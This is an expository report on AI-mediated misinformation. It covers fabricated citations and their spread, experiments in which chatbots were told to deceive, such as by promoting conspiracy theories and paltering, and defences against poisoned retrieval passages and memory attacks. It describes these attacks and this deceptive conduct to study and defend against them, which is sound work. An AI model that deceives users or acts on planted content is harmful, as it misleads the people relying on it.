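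The tests ran from June to September 2025, so they cover older models, and 15 papers are too few to rank tools with similar scores. Some answers also changed when the researchers repeated the question. Consensus's answers received a different mark in 19 of 75 cases, about one in four, so a user who checked a paper's status once could easily have received the wrong answer.

Models are also poor at spotting nonexistent references, at least when they rely on their own knowledge. In *GhostCite*'s tests, they correctly judged whether a citation was valid only 38% of the time on average, worse than a coin toss. An author who asks a chatbot to check references it just supplied may therefore gain only false confidence. A reliable check requires looking up each reference in a database.

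### How copies make a fabrication harder to detect

Databases can also list papers that do not exist. Google Scholar creates entries for works it knows only from other papers' reference lists. This is useful for old books that are not online, but an invented paper can also get an entry once someone cites it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that match no real publication. An author who searches for one of these titles will find the entry and may take it as proof that the paper exists.

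The audits are least likely to count the fabricated references that have been copied most. Zhao and colleagues counted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited a work with the same title. This rule prevents false alarms about obscure works, but a fabricated reference would also pass once enough authors had copied it. Topaz's team would miss the same cases because it classed a reference as fabricated only if no database had it.

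Fabrications in the literature can return to models in two ways. A chatbot that searches can retrieve an affected paper immediately, as Copilot did with the blog posts about bixonimania. Developers can also train new models on the paper, since open-access papers are a common source of training text. Models learned the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" this way. Researchers who use these models may then repeat the falsehood in new papers, which other models can retrieve or be trained on.

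### A simple model of the loop

A short formula can illustrate when such a cycle makes the problem grow. Let F(t) be the number of papers in the literature that contain a fabrication in year t. Then

F(t+1) = F(t)(1 + k − r) + s

Here k is the copying rate, the average number of new papers each year that copy the fabrication from one existing paper, either directly or through a chatbot. The removal rate, r, is the share of affected papers that journals correct or retract each year, and s is the number of papers each year that introduce new fabrications.

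If journals remove fabrications faster than authors copy them (r is greater than k), the total settles at s/(r − k). If the two rates are equal, the total grows by s every year. If copying is faster, the total grows by more each year, and it keeps growing even if s falls to zero.

The following table gives the total number of affected papers after ten years, starting from 1,000. The values of k and s, and two of the values of r, are invented.

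| Copying (k) | Removal (r) | With 100 new fabrications a year | With no new fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 1,000 | 349 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 2,565 | 1,397 |
| 0.20 | 0.016 | 7,813 | 5,414 |

The removal rate of 0.016 comes from the Lancet audit. Columbia Nursing reports that publishers had not corrected, retracted or otherwise acted on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit. The remaining 1.6% is only a rough stand-in for a yearly rate, because many of the papers were a few months old and publishers can take much longer than that to act, as *Cureus* did with bixonimania. Publishers may also act faster now that they have heard of the problem.

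Nobody has measured k. According to Topaz, other papers already cite some of the fabricated references, so k is above zero, but most invented references may never be copied, while a few spread widely. A chatbot that recommends the same invented paper to a thousand users could raise k considerably, and software that looks up every reference before submission would lower both k and s.

The last column is relevant to whether better models would solve the problem. They would reduce s, perhaps to almost nothing. The literature would then recover slowly in the first row, but it would keep getting worse in the bottom two, because authors would still be copying fabrications from existing papers faster than journals removed them. Topaz similarly told Retraction Watch that the contamination "does not go away when the AI gets better".

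The formula treats every fabrication as equally harmful and assumes constant rates, although the audits found that new fabrications were increasing quickly. It also counts affected papers rather than their share of the literature. If the total number of papers grows by 5% a year, a stock of fabrications that grows by 3.4%, as in the third row when no new ones are added, makes up a smaller share each year. In the bottom row, the stock would grow by 18.4% a year and double in about four years. To stop that growth if copying did not change, journals would have to correct a fifth of all affected papers every year, more than twelve times the share that had received any action by the time of the Lancet audit.

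## What manipulated answers do to belief and trust

Manipulated answers can lead people to believe falsehoods, or to stop believing reliable sources once they learn that such answers exist. The evidence for the first effect is much stronger because researchers can measure a person's beliefs before and after a conversation with a chatbot. A loss of trust is harder to trace to manipulation because trust changes slowly and for many reasons.

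### Persuasion by conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments on persuasion by chatbots, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* and later published in *Science*. They recruited 76,977 adults in Britain, who rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. Most then chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

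The conversations moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points. Talking to GPT-4o had a 41% larger effect than reading a 200-word message it had written. A chatbot's answer to a single question is more like the short message than a nine-minute debate, so an answer manipulated through planted web pages would probably move opinions less than these conversations did.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. Prompting a model to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was prompted only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. But the emphasis on facts made the models less accurate. Fact-checking software rated 62% of claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o accurate when it was prompted to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other prompts. The most persuasive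 combination of methods had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of the claims made with it were inaccurate.

The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that makes many claims in a few minutes runs out of accurate ones.

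Newer models can be more persuasive than expert debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters took a minute and a half to write replies of about 54 words, while the models produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate real money to Save the Children, which shows that it can influence behavior as well as survey answers.

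### False explanations and conspiracy theories

Most of the political statements in these experiments were matters of opinion. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI feedback affected belief in claims that were definitely true or false. In the main analysis, 589 people each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each headline true or false, sometimes wrongly, and people could revise their ratings. Some people saw only the label, and others also saw an explanation by GPT-3.

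In this experiment, wrong labels and deceptive explanations lowered belief in true headlines more than they raised belief in false ones. A wrong label alone lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points and raised belief in false ones by 0.71. Adding a deceptive explanation lowered belief in true headlines by a further 0.72 points and raised belief in false ones by a further 0.32. The statistical model appears to compare wrong labels with correct ones, so these figures include the lost benefit of a correct label.

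Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty may be the reason, as with false news on social media. Honest explanations may also often have confirmed what people already thought, leaving less to change. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected. Explanations whose conclusions did not follow from their premises were less convincing, but this gives people little protection now because current models make far fewer such mistakes than GPT-3.

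Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether truth gives a chatbot a persuasive advantage in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The table gives the average change in belief and the share of the model's claims that fact-checking software rated false when it argued for the theory.

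| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Unless the researchers told the model to be accurate, it was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. Debunking produced more very large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking group moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% in the promotion group. A fourth recent model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. So a developer can build a model that resists such instructions, but the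 developers of the other three had not done so.

Lying more did not make a model more persuasive here either. Claude's share of false claims was less than half of Gemini's, but Claude raised belief by more. Even the most accurate quarter of GPT-4o's conversations in the first two experiments raised belief by about 11 points. GPT-4o did this by paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Checking each sentence for accuracy can miss a misleading selection of facts, just as it can miss the euphemisms in models' answers about disputed history.

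These results probably overstate the effect of a typical planted page. The models in both studies were instructed to deceive, and Costello's had a whole conversation to do it. A chatbot that finds a planted page usually repeats the claim once, without trying to persuade anyone. Costello and colleagues also chose undecided people, so their results may not apply to firm believers or sceptics.

The false beliefs may also spread less than the ratings suggest. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the proportion who would publicly support the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promotion by Claude or Grok raised it by less than nine points, an increase that could have been due to chance. The posts were hypothetical, but people seem to be more careful about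 what they publish than about what they privately believe.

### How long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues found that a month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the change in their opinions remained.

There is no such figure for the conspiracy theories, because the researchers corrected the misled participants immediately. They told each person that the model had been misleading, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, average belief fell by 19.2 points after the correction, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant in the second experiment talked to GPT-4o about whether the government was spraying "chemtrails". Their confidence that it was rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10% after the correction.

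Victims of real manipulation rarely get a correction like this. Many never learn that an answer was false, and those who do may read a brief notice weeks later. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reviews decades of research on the continued influence effect, in which a false claim continues to affect people's reasoning after it is retracted. Corrections work better when they replace the false explanation with another one. Someone who learns that the story about 183 arsonists was wrong may still blame arson for Australia's bushfires unless the correction explains what else started them.

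The effect of a correction can also fade. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) describes a study in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain in which fact-checks still had a detectable effect after two weeks. But fact-checks about COVID-19 in the United States, Britain and Canada lost their effect within weeks. If people forget the correction sooner than the claim, the false belief can return.

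### How much people trust AI answers

The polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries in mid-2025 for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*. On average, 29% said they trusted ChatGPT, and 18% said they trusted Gemini. Among people who had seen AI-generated answers in search results, 50% said they trusted them. Many said they checked such answers on health or politics against other sources. However, only a third said they always or often clicked the links, and 28% said they rarely or never did.

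Trust is lower when the question is about news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 20% of people trusted news from chatbots, while 37% trusted most news most of the time. But 44% of chatbot users trusted the news they provided, compared with 17% of non-users. These figures produce an average of 20% only if users make up about a ninth of the sample:

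0.11 × 44% + 0.89 × 17% ≈ 20%

That is close to the 10% who used chatbots for news each week, so the low overall figure mostly reflects the opinions of people who do not get news this way. Good experiences may have made users more trusting, or trusting people may have been more willing to start using chatbots. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

Trust also affects how easily a chatbot can mislead someone. In Danry's experiment, wrong labels had a larger effect on people who trusted AI more. Costello and colleagues found that more trusting participants changed their beliefs more, whether the model promoted a theory or debunked it. Frequent AI users changed theirs less, perhaps because they had seen chatbots make mistakes.

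### Why trust should match reliability

People who never believed a chatbot would not be misled by its manipulated answers, but they would also lose the accurate ones. As Marchal and colleagues point out, nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone depends on the knowledge of others. The aim should therefore be to trust a source as much as its record justifies.

A small amount of manipulation can make this much more expensive. Suppose that a chatbot's honest answers are 95% accurate, and that attackers turn 2% of all its answers into falsehoods. The probability that an answer is true is then

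0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931

Out of 1,000 answers from the chatbot, 931 are true, 49 are ordinary mistakes and 20 are manipulated. A reader who needs to be 94% certain could accept the answers unchecked before the manipulation, but can't now, because only 93.1% are true. The manipulated answers look like the others, so the reader has to check every answer, which means checking 50 for every manipulated one.

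In this example, whether manipulation changes a reader's habits depends on how much certainty the reader needs. Someone who needs only 90% can still rely on the answers without checking them, and someone who needs 99% had to check everything anyway. Only people whose standard lies between 93.1% and 95% have to start checking. But for a reader who needs 94%, manipulating just over 1% of answers would have been enough to make checking necessary.

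Readers can avoid most of this checking if they know where manipulation is likely. Suppose that all 20 manipulated answers are among 100 on subjects with few reliable sources, such as an obscure treaty or a new supplement. If the chatbot's honest answers are equally accurate on all subjects, the other 900 answers are still 95% reliable, but the 100 are only 76% reliable (0.80 × 0.95). Readers then have to check 100 answers instead of 1,000. General advice to trust chatbots less would make readers too doubtful of the 900 and might still leave them too trusting of the 100.

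Attackers can interfere with this kind of judgement by imitating the signs of a reliable source. Moldoveanu and Baum (2026) argue in *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models* that public claims rest on chains of testimony, inference and institutional approval, and that manipulators exploit the commitments that normally make such claims trustworthy. For example, a reference to a nonexistent paper can mislead readers because they rely on the convention that authors have read what they cite.

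### Warnings and the liar's dividend

Readers decide what to check based on how much manipulation they believe there is. Suppose people expect a chatbot to be right 95% of the time when its answers haven't been manipulated. If news reports convince them that attackers control 10% of its answers, they will put its reliability at 85.5% (0.90 × 0.95), even if the true rate of manipulation is close to zero.

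Experiments on other kinds of misinformation show that warnings can also make people doubt accurate information. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton et al., 2020) found that a general warning about misleading articles lowered belief in both false and true headlines. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken et al., 2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in both false and accurate information. A warning may still be worthwhile if it removes more false beliefs than true ones, but exaggerated warnings could cause some of the distrust they are meant to prevent.

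General doubt also helps people who want to deny the truth. As the public learns how easy it is to fake evidence, a guilty person can more plausibly dismiss real evidence as fake, an effect the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this effect in *The Liar's Dividend*, which reports five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about real political scandals and then saw how the politician might have responded. Falsely calling the story misinformation won back some support and worked better than apologising or staying silent. But it worked mainly against written reports and hardly at all against video, and it did not lower general trust in the media.

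Chatbots' answers are text and rarely come with a recording, so they may be easy to dismiss in the same way, though the experiments did not test this. For example, a politician could respond to an accurate answer about a scandal by pointing to the Pravda network and claiming that Russia had corrupted the chatbot.

There is still no good evidence that deliberate manipulation of language models has lowered public trust. The University of Oxford announced in June 2026 that trust in news was at its lowest since the Reuters Institute began measuring it in 2015, after falling in 29 of 48 countries and regions. But trust can fall for many reasons, and only a tenth of the people surveyed used chatbots for news each week.

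In Costello's experiments, people's trust in AI rose after a model manipulated them. In the first experiment, average trust rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the model had promoted a conspiracy theory and by 0.37 after it had debunked one. When all four experiments are combined, trust is slightly higher after debunking, so it is unclear which kind of conversation raises trust more. People gave these ratings before they learned that the model had misled them, which suggests that manipulation does not damage trust while it remains hidden. To find out what happens when people discover the manipulation, researchers would have to tell a randomly chosen group of users that an answer they had received was manipulated, then measure for several months whether they still believed accurate answers.

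### The case that the fears are overstated

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. The first of three concerns they considered was that AI might increase the quantity of misinformation. False stories were already plentiful and easy to produce before ChatGPT, yet most people saw few of them, and a small group who went looking for them consumed most of them. If demand limits how many false stories people read, producing ten times as many will not make people read ten times as many. Allen and colleagues had estimated in 2020 that fake news made up only about 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet.

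The second was quality. People who spread misinformation could already write convincing text and edit photographs, but often did not bother because crude material worked well enough. Reliable news outlets can also use AI to improve their work. The third was personalisation. Simon and colleagues pointed out that there was little evidence that tailored political messages are much more persuasive than ordinary ones, and that these messages still have to reach the people they target and hold their attention.

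Later research supports much of this. Personalisation had a small benefit in the British experiments, as Simon and colleagues would have expected. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay argued that AI had not had the dramatic effect on the 2024 elections that many people had predicted. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may not choose to have long political discussions with a chatbot unless they are paid. In the 2026 Reuters Institute survey, only 1% of people called AI their main source of news.

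The argument about demand is weaker for chatbots that answer factual questions. Unlike someone who scrolls past a false story on social media, a person who asks a chatbot whether a medicine is safe wants an accurate answer and will probably read the one they get, even if it repeats a false claim from a planted page.

Many people now ask chatbots such questions. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted in February 2026. About four in ten used chatbots to search for information, and six in ten read the AI summaries in search results. Only 13% used chatbots for news, so surveys about news miss most of the times a false answer could reach someone. In the six countries that YouGov surveyed for the Reuters Institute, the share of people using AI weekly to get information rose from 11% to 24% in a year.

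But using chatbots often does not mean seeing many manipulated answers. Most questions concern subjects with plenty of reliable pages, and even when Greene and Shapiro asked questions based on Kremlin propaganda, fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with it. The effect of a planted claim on average opinion is roughly

share of people who receive the claim × change in belief × share of the change that lasts

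Suppose 1% of adults receive a false answer that moves their belief by 12 points, as GPT-4o did when it promoted conspiracy theories, and 40% of the change remains after a month. Average belief would then have moved by 0.05 points (0.01 × 12 × 0.4), too little for an ordinary survey to detect. If the claim appeared in search summaries that reached 30% of adults, the shift would be 1.4 points, enough to matter in a close referendum. Both figures are probably too high, because a single answer is likely to persuade less than a whole conversation. To reach 30% of adults, the claim would also have to appear in answers to a very common question, where it would face the most competition from accurate pages.

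The sceptics' case is therefore strong for elections and public opinion, where an effect has to reach many people to matter, but weaker for narrow questions on which people act directly. In a country with 50 million adults, 1% is half a million people, and a false answer about the dose of a medicine could injure some of them without changing what the public as a whole believes.

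## Technical defences and what they can stop

A developer can try to keep a falsehood out of the training data, out of the pages and memories a model reads, or out of the final answer. Most of these defences check a claim against other information, such as other pages or the model's own knowledge, so they tend to work worst on obscure subjects, where there is little to check against.

### Filtering and checking what a model learns

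The easiest way to protect training data is to discard every page from known propaganda sites, using lists that researchers already keep. DFRLab used CheckFirst's public dashboard of content from the Pravda network to look for the network's pages in Common Crawl. A single rule would remove every page archived from the network's English-language site. Developers can also block the same sites from a chatbot's search, with immediate effect. DFRLab thinks audits of public archives matter most for open models and smaller developers, which rely more on these archives and filter them less strictly.

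Blocking a list of sites does not catch copies of their text on other sites, and such copies accounted for most of the Chinese state wording in the *Nature* study. DFRLab found that Llama 3.1 could reproduce, almost word for word, a press release in which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN promoted a documentary about the Iraq War. A filter that blocked only CGTN's website would miss copies of the press release elsewhere. Developers could filter by wording instead of web address, but this would also remove articles that quote propaganda to refute it.

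After poisoning their medical models, Alber and colleagues tried to catch the resulting errors in the models' answers. They used a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Their software compares the medical claims in an answer with the links in the graph. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content (its recall), with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged content that really is harmful:

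F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Solving for precision gives about 80%, so roughly one warning in five was a false alarm. (*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives a precision of 81.3%, but that would make the F1 score 86.3%.)

False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where harmful answers are presumably rarer. If half the test material was harmful, the check must have wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless half. At that rate, if only 100 of 10,000 answers were harmful, the check would catch 92 of them but also flag about 2,300 harmless ones. A hospital could use the check to choose answers for a second look, but could hardly block every answer it flagged.

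Medicine suits this method because it has large databases of established facts. No comparable database covers every treaty in history. Even in medicine, a true claim may be missing from the graph because it is new.

### Giving reliable sources more weight

If search software ranks pages only by relevance, an attacker can push a page up the rankings by writing it to match a particular question. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each page's relevance by a score for the reliability of its source. For example, a planted page with a relevance of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.3 would score 0.27, while a genuine page with a relevance of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.9 would score 0.54.

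Somebody has to set the reliability scores, and checking sources by hand is slow. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, had software estimate them. It collects each source's answers to a set of factual questions, and at first treats the most common answer to each question as correct. A source's reliability, w, is the share of its answers that match. The software then gives each source a weight of

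N × w − 1

where N is the number of sources, and repeats the vote with the new weights until they settle. When a user later asks a question, the answer with the largest total weight wins.

With five sources, a reliability score of 0.9 gives a weight of 3.5, and a score of 0.3 gives 0.5. Two good sources (total weight 7) would outvote three bad ones (1.5). But if the three bad sources were scored at 0.7, their total would be 7.5 and they would win. An attacker might earn that score by copying accurate articles on every subject except one. Sites under the same control could also raise one another's scores by giving the same answers.

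Language models favour some sources over others. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting statements about fictional people, places and products, with each statement attributed to a source. Eleven of the models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. The agencies and newspapers were also fictional, so a plausible name was enough to make the models favour a source's statements. This helps sellers and propagandists who pose as news outlets.

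Repeating a claim from a less credible source could make language models prefer it to a claim from a more credible source. Schuster and colleagues reduced this effect by up to 79.2% with further training, while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences between sources.

### Answering from each passage separately

Normally a model reads all the retrieved passages together, so one planted passage can affect how it uses the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu et al., 2024) proposes RobustRAG, which has the model answer the question from each passage alone and then combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a majority vote. Free-text answers are harder to combine because two correct answers may use different words, so one version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and discards those that appear in too few answers.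 The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages. An attacker gains nothing by repeating a word within one passage, because each answer can add only one to a keyword's count.

Xiang and colleagues tested the keyword version of RobustRAG on 100 questions about recent news, with ten passages per question, one of them planted. With the small model Mistral-7B, it reduced the success rate of false passages from 80% to 15%. Without an attack, it answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. The researchers also proved that for 38% of the questions, no single planted passage could prevent a correct answer, whatever it said. Across several tasks, the two versions of RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system.

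Voting depends on having enough genuine passages. If a search for the winner at Waterloo returns ten passages and three falsely name Napoleon, the correct answer wins by seven votes to three. If a search about a minor battle returns three false passages and only two genuine ones, the false answer wins by three to two. In the case of the invented Treaty of Karlsholm, the two genuine pages on Danish trade do not mention a treaty, so the model answers "I don't know" from each of them. RobustRAG leaves such answers out, and the false answer wins by three to nil. Giving reliable sources more weight does not help, because their pages produced no votes.

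The keyword version can let a false answer through even when only a minority of the answers are false. For short answers, its default settings keep any keyword found in at least three answers or a fifth of them, whichever is fewer. With ten answers, the threshold is two, so the three planted passages would get their keyword onto the list with the correct one, and the model would have to choose between them. A higher threshold would remove the false keyword, but it would also remove correct answers that only a few pages support.

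Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that if there are at least as many false passages as useful ones, even a person could not work out the right answer from the passages alone.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) combines separate answers with search rankings. It finds the largest group of passages whose answers do not contradict one another, breaking ties in favour of higher-ranked pages. In one test, a malicious instruction in the top passage reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 66.6% to 31.2%. With the defence, accuracy fell only from 66.0% to 59.6%. The main mathematical guarantee assumes that attackers control at most a fifth of the passages. The ranking is useful only if it is hard to manipulate, and Germain's hot dog article shows how easily a page can reach the top when nobody else has written about a subject.

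### Why filters do better in tests than they may in practice

Other defences try to remove planted passages before the model reads them. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested several of these on systems that retrieve five passages per question. One filter looked for unusual gaps between the passages' search scores, since a passage written for a particular question tends to score much higher than the rest. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article, the filter stopped 59 of 60 otherwise successful attacks that used one planted passage. When the attacker planted five, it stopped none of 96, because the planted passages dominated the results and left no unusual gap to detect.

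Voting, tested with an adapted version of RobustRAG's keyword method, also got worse. The share of answers that another model judged to endorse the false claim rose from 38% with one planted passage to 71% with five. With TrustRAG, which removes suspicious passages and then compares the rest with the model's own knowledge, the share stayed at about 10%. But this comparison can help only if the model knows something about the subject, and it would know nothing about Karlsholm. TrustRAG's answers were also often vague. On 200 HotpotQA questions without any attack, the judging model could not tell whether 147 of its answers were correct, compared with 80 without a defence.

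*GuardRAG* (2026) searches for groups of passages that resemble one another too closely, so it works less well when only a few planted passages are present, the opposite weakness from the filter that looks for score gaps. It may also discard genuine sources that agree, such as several encyclopaedias giving the same date. *RAGuard* (2026) examines how much a passage changes the answer, and can wrongly flag passages that are merely opinionated or unusual. It could therefore flag a passage by a historian who was right to challenge the accepted account.

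A filter may also succeed in a test by detecting something that a real attacker would avoid. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences. In eight, the planted passages contained the exact question the system would later be asked, because the researchers had followed PoisonedRAG's method. Five others used passages with unusual lengths or repeated text. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's passages, 93% of the passages still reached the search results, but the share that one published filter missed rose from 19% to 76%. Twelve of the evaluations did not report how often the defence, as actually used, flagged harmless passages, so a reader cannot tell a good filter from one that flags almost everything.

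More thorough filtering takes time. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, tested a filter against an attacker who knew how it worked and reworded the planted text to evade it. Having a language model check the passages for consistency cut the attack's success rate from 32% to 15%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. That delay may be acceptable for a research report that takes ten minutes to write, but not for an ordinary search. Filtering is harder when an attacker mixes several kinds of planted text. On one set of questions, accuracy in *ShieldRAG* (2026) fell from 85–87% with five planted documents of a single kind to 77% with a mixture.

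### Safeguards for memory

Filters that scan for hidden commands protect an assistant's memory poorly, because they miss many plausible false facts and some also block harmless text. In tests by Dash and colleagues, a filter called DataFilter caught 23% of memory attacks and flagged 53% of harmless text.

A simpler defence is for the assistant to save less to memory. In these tests, OpenClaw, the more cautious of the two agents, saved planted material in 34% of cases on average, compared with 67% for HERMES. But a cautious assistant will also fail to save things its user wanted it to remember.

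An assistant could also ask before it saves a note, so that the user can reject a false one. But people often agree to routine requests without reading them, and commands triggered by the user's agreement were among the most successful attacks on both agents. To be useful, the request would have to show the exact note and where it came from, such as "from a web page you opened on Tuesday".

If each saved note had a label recording its source, the assistant could give less weight to notes from web pages, or ignore them when answering medical questions, even after the user had approved them. Dash and colleagues recommend such labels, and also recommend keeping outside text separate from the user's own words when the assistant decides what to save, but they did not test either measure. The software would also have to keep the labels when it merges or rewrites notes. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory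 Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which saved notes sometimes expressed a claim more confidently than the user had. Editing the notes made the agents rely on the claim less.

Expiry dates limit how long a planted note can remain stored until a relevant question triggers it. But a fixed date also removes notes that are still needed, such as a record of a user's allergy. Some systems instead keep the notes they have used most often or most recently. Lin and colleagues warn that this may preserve a frequently used planted note while discarding legitimate ones.

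Deleting the original note may not be enough if the assistant has already built on it. In another experiment that Lin and colleagues describe, an agent learned new skills from its earlier ones, some of which were harmful. Removing the harmful originals recovered little of the performance the agent had lost. Removing everything derived from them as well recovered more, but still not all of it. To find and remove derived notes in practice, the software would need a record of which notes came from which. Restoring a copy of the whole memory from before the attack doesn't require such a record, but the user loses every genuine note saved since.

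### Doubt, abstention and citations

If a falsehood still reaches the context, the model can be prompted to question it. A cautionary prompt greatly reduced the number of invented medical details that GPT-5 accepted, but a similar prompt had the opposite effect in Dahal and Xiong's tests of Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model. With one planted passage, the share of answers endorsing the false claim rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. The results may differ because GPT-5 could recognise most of the invented terms as fake from its own knowledge, whereas Llama 3 8B had to work out which passage was unreliable without instructions for doing so.

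A model should also be able to admit that it does not know. This is easier if the model is well calibrated, meaning that the statements it makes with 80% confidence are true about 80% of the time. Whether it should then answer depends on the cost of an error. Suppose that a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses c points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

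p − c(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). If there is no penalty, guessing always pays. A penalty of one point makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, and a penalty of nine points raises the threshold to 90%, which might suit questions about the dose of a medicine. Kalai and colleagues proposed this kind of scoring so that developers would stop rewarding guesses.

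The leading models of late 2026 vary widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and measures the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), and the others come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). The last column below shows what each rate would mean for a model that got 60 of 100 questions right. The 60 is invented, and the models' real scores differ.

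| Model | Guessed when it did not know | Wrong answers per 100 questions, if 60 were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2 |

Developers can evidently build a capable model that seldom guesses, but these figures do not show how a model behaves when a planted page seems to supply the missing fact. Even a model that seldom guesses might be confident that the Treaty of Karlsholm existed after reading three pages about it.

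To handle such cases, a model has to consider how good its sources are, and older open models did this poorly. Schuster and colleagues gave models two equally plausible but contradictory statements and included "Can't be answered" among the options. All three versions of OLMo-2 gave that option a probability of about 1% or less, while one version of Qwen2.5 gave it 59%. Naming the sources made little difference to most models.

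A developer could require two independent sources before a chatbot states a fact. This would have stopped the first answers about the hot dog championship, but it would also stop a chatbot from giving a village library's opening hours, which may appear only on the library's website. The chatbot could instead give the answer and tell readers that it comes from a single page, which would give them some warning.

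Software can also check whether a cited page supports the sentence that cites it. Hwang and colleagues include a similar step in their system, in which a separate model scores how well each answer agrees with the retrieved text. If the score is too low, the system replaces the answer with "I don't know". This kind of check can catch a made-up claim attached to a real link, which automated reference checking misses because it catches only papers that do not exist. It cannot catch a false claim taken from a planted page, because the page supports the claim. Marchal and colleagues want people to be able to test what AI systems tell them, and accurate citations make this possible. But many readers never open the links, so the software should check them before the answer appears.

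### Signatures and watermarks

Signed provenance shows who issued a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A camera, an editing program or an AI image generator attaches a record of how it made or altered the file. The software also computes a hash, a short code that would almost certainly be different if the file changed. It then signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to verify the signature, and a certificate identifies the signer.

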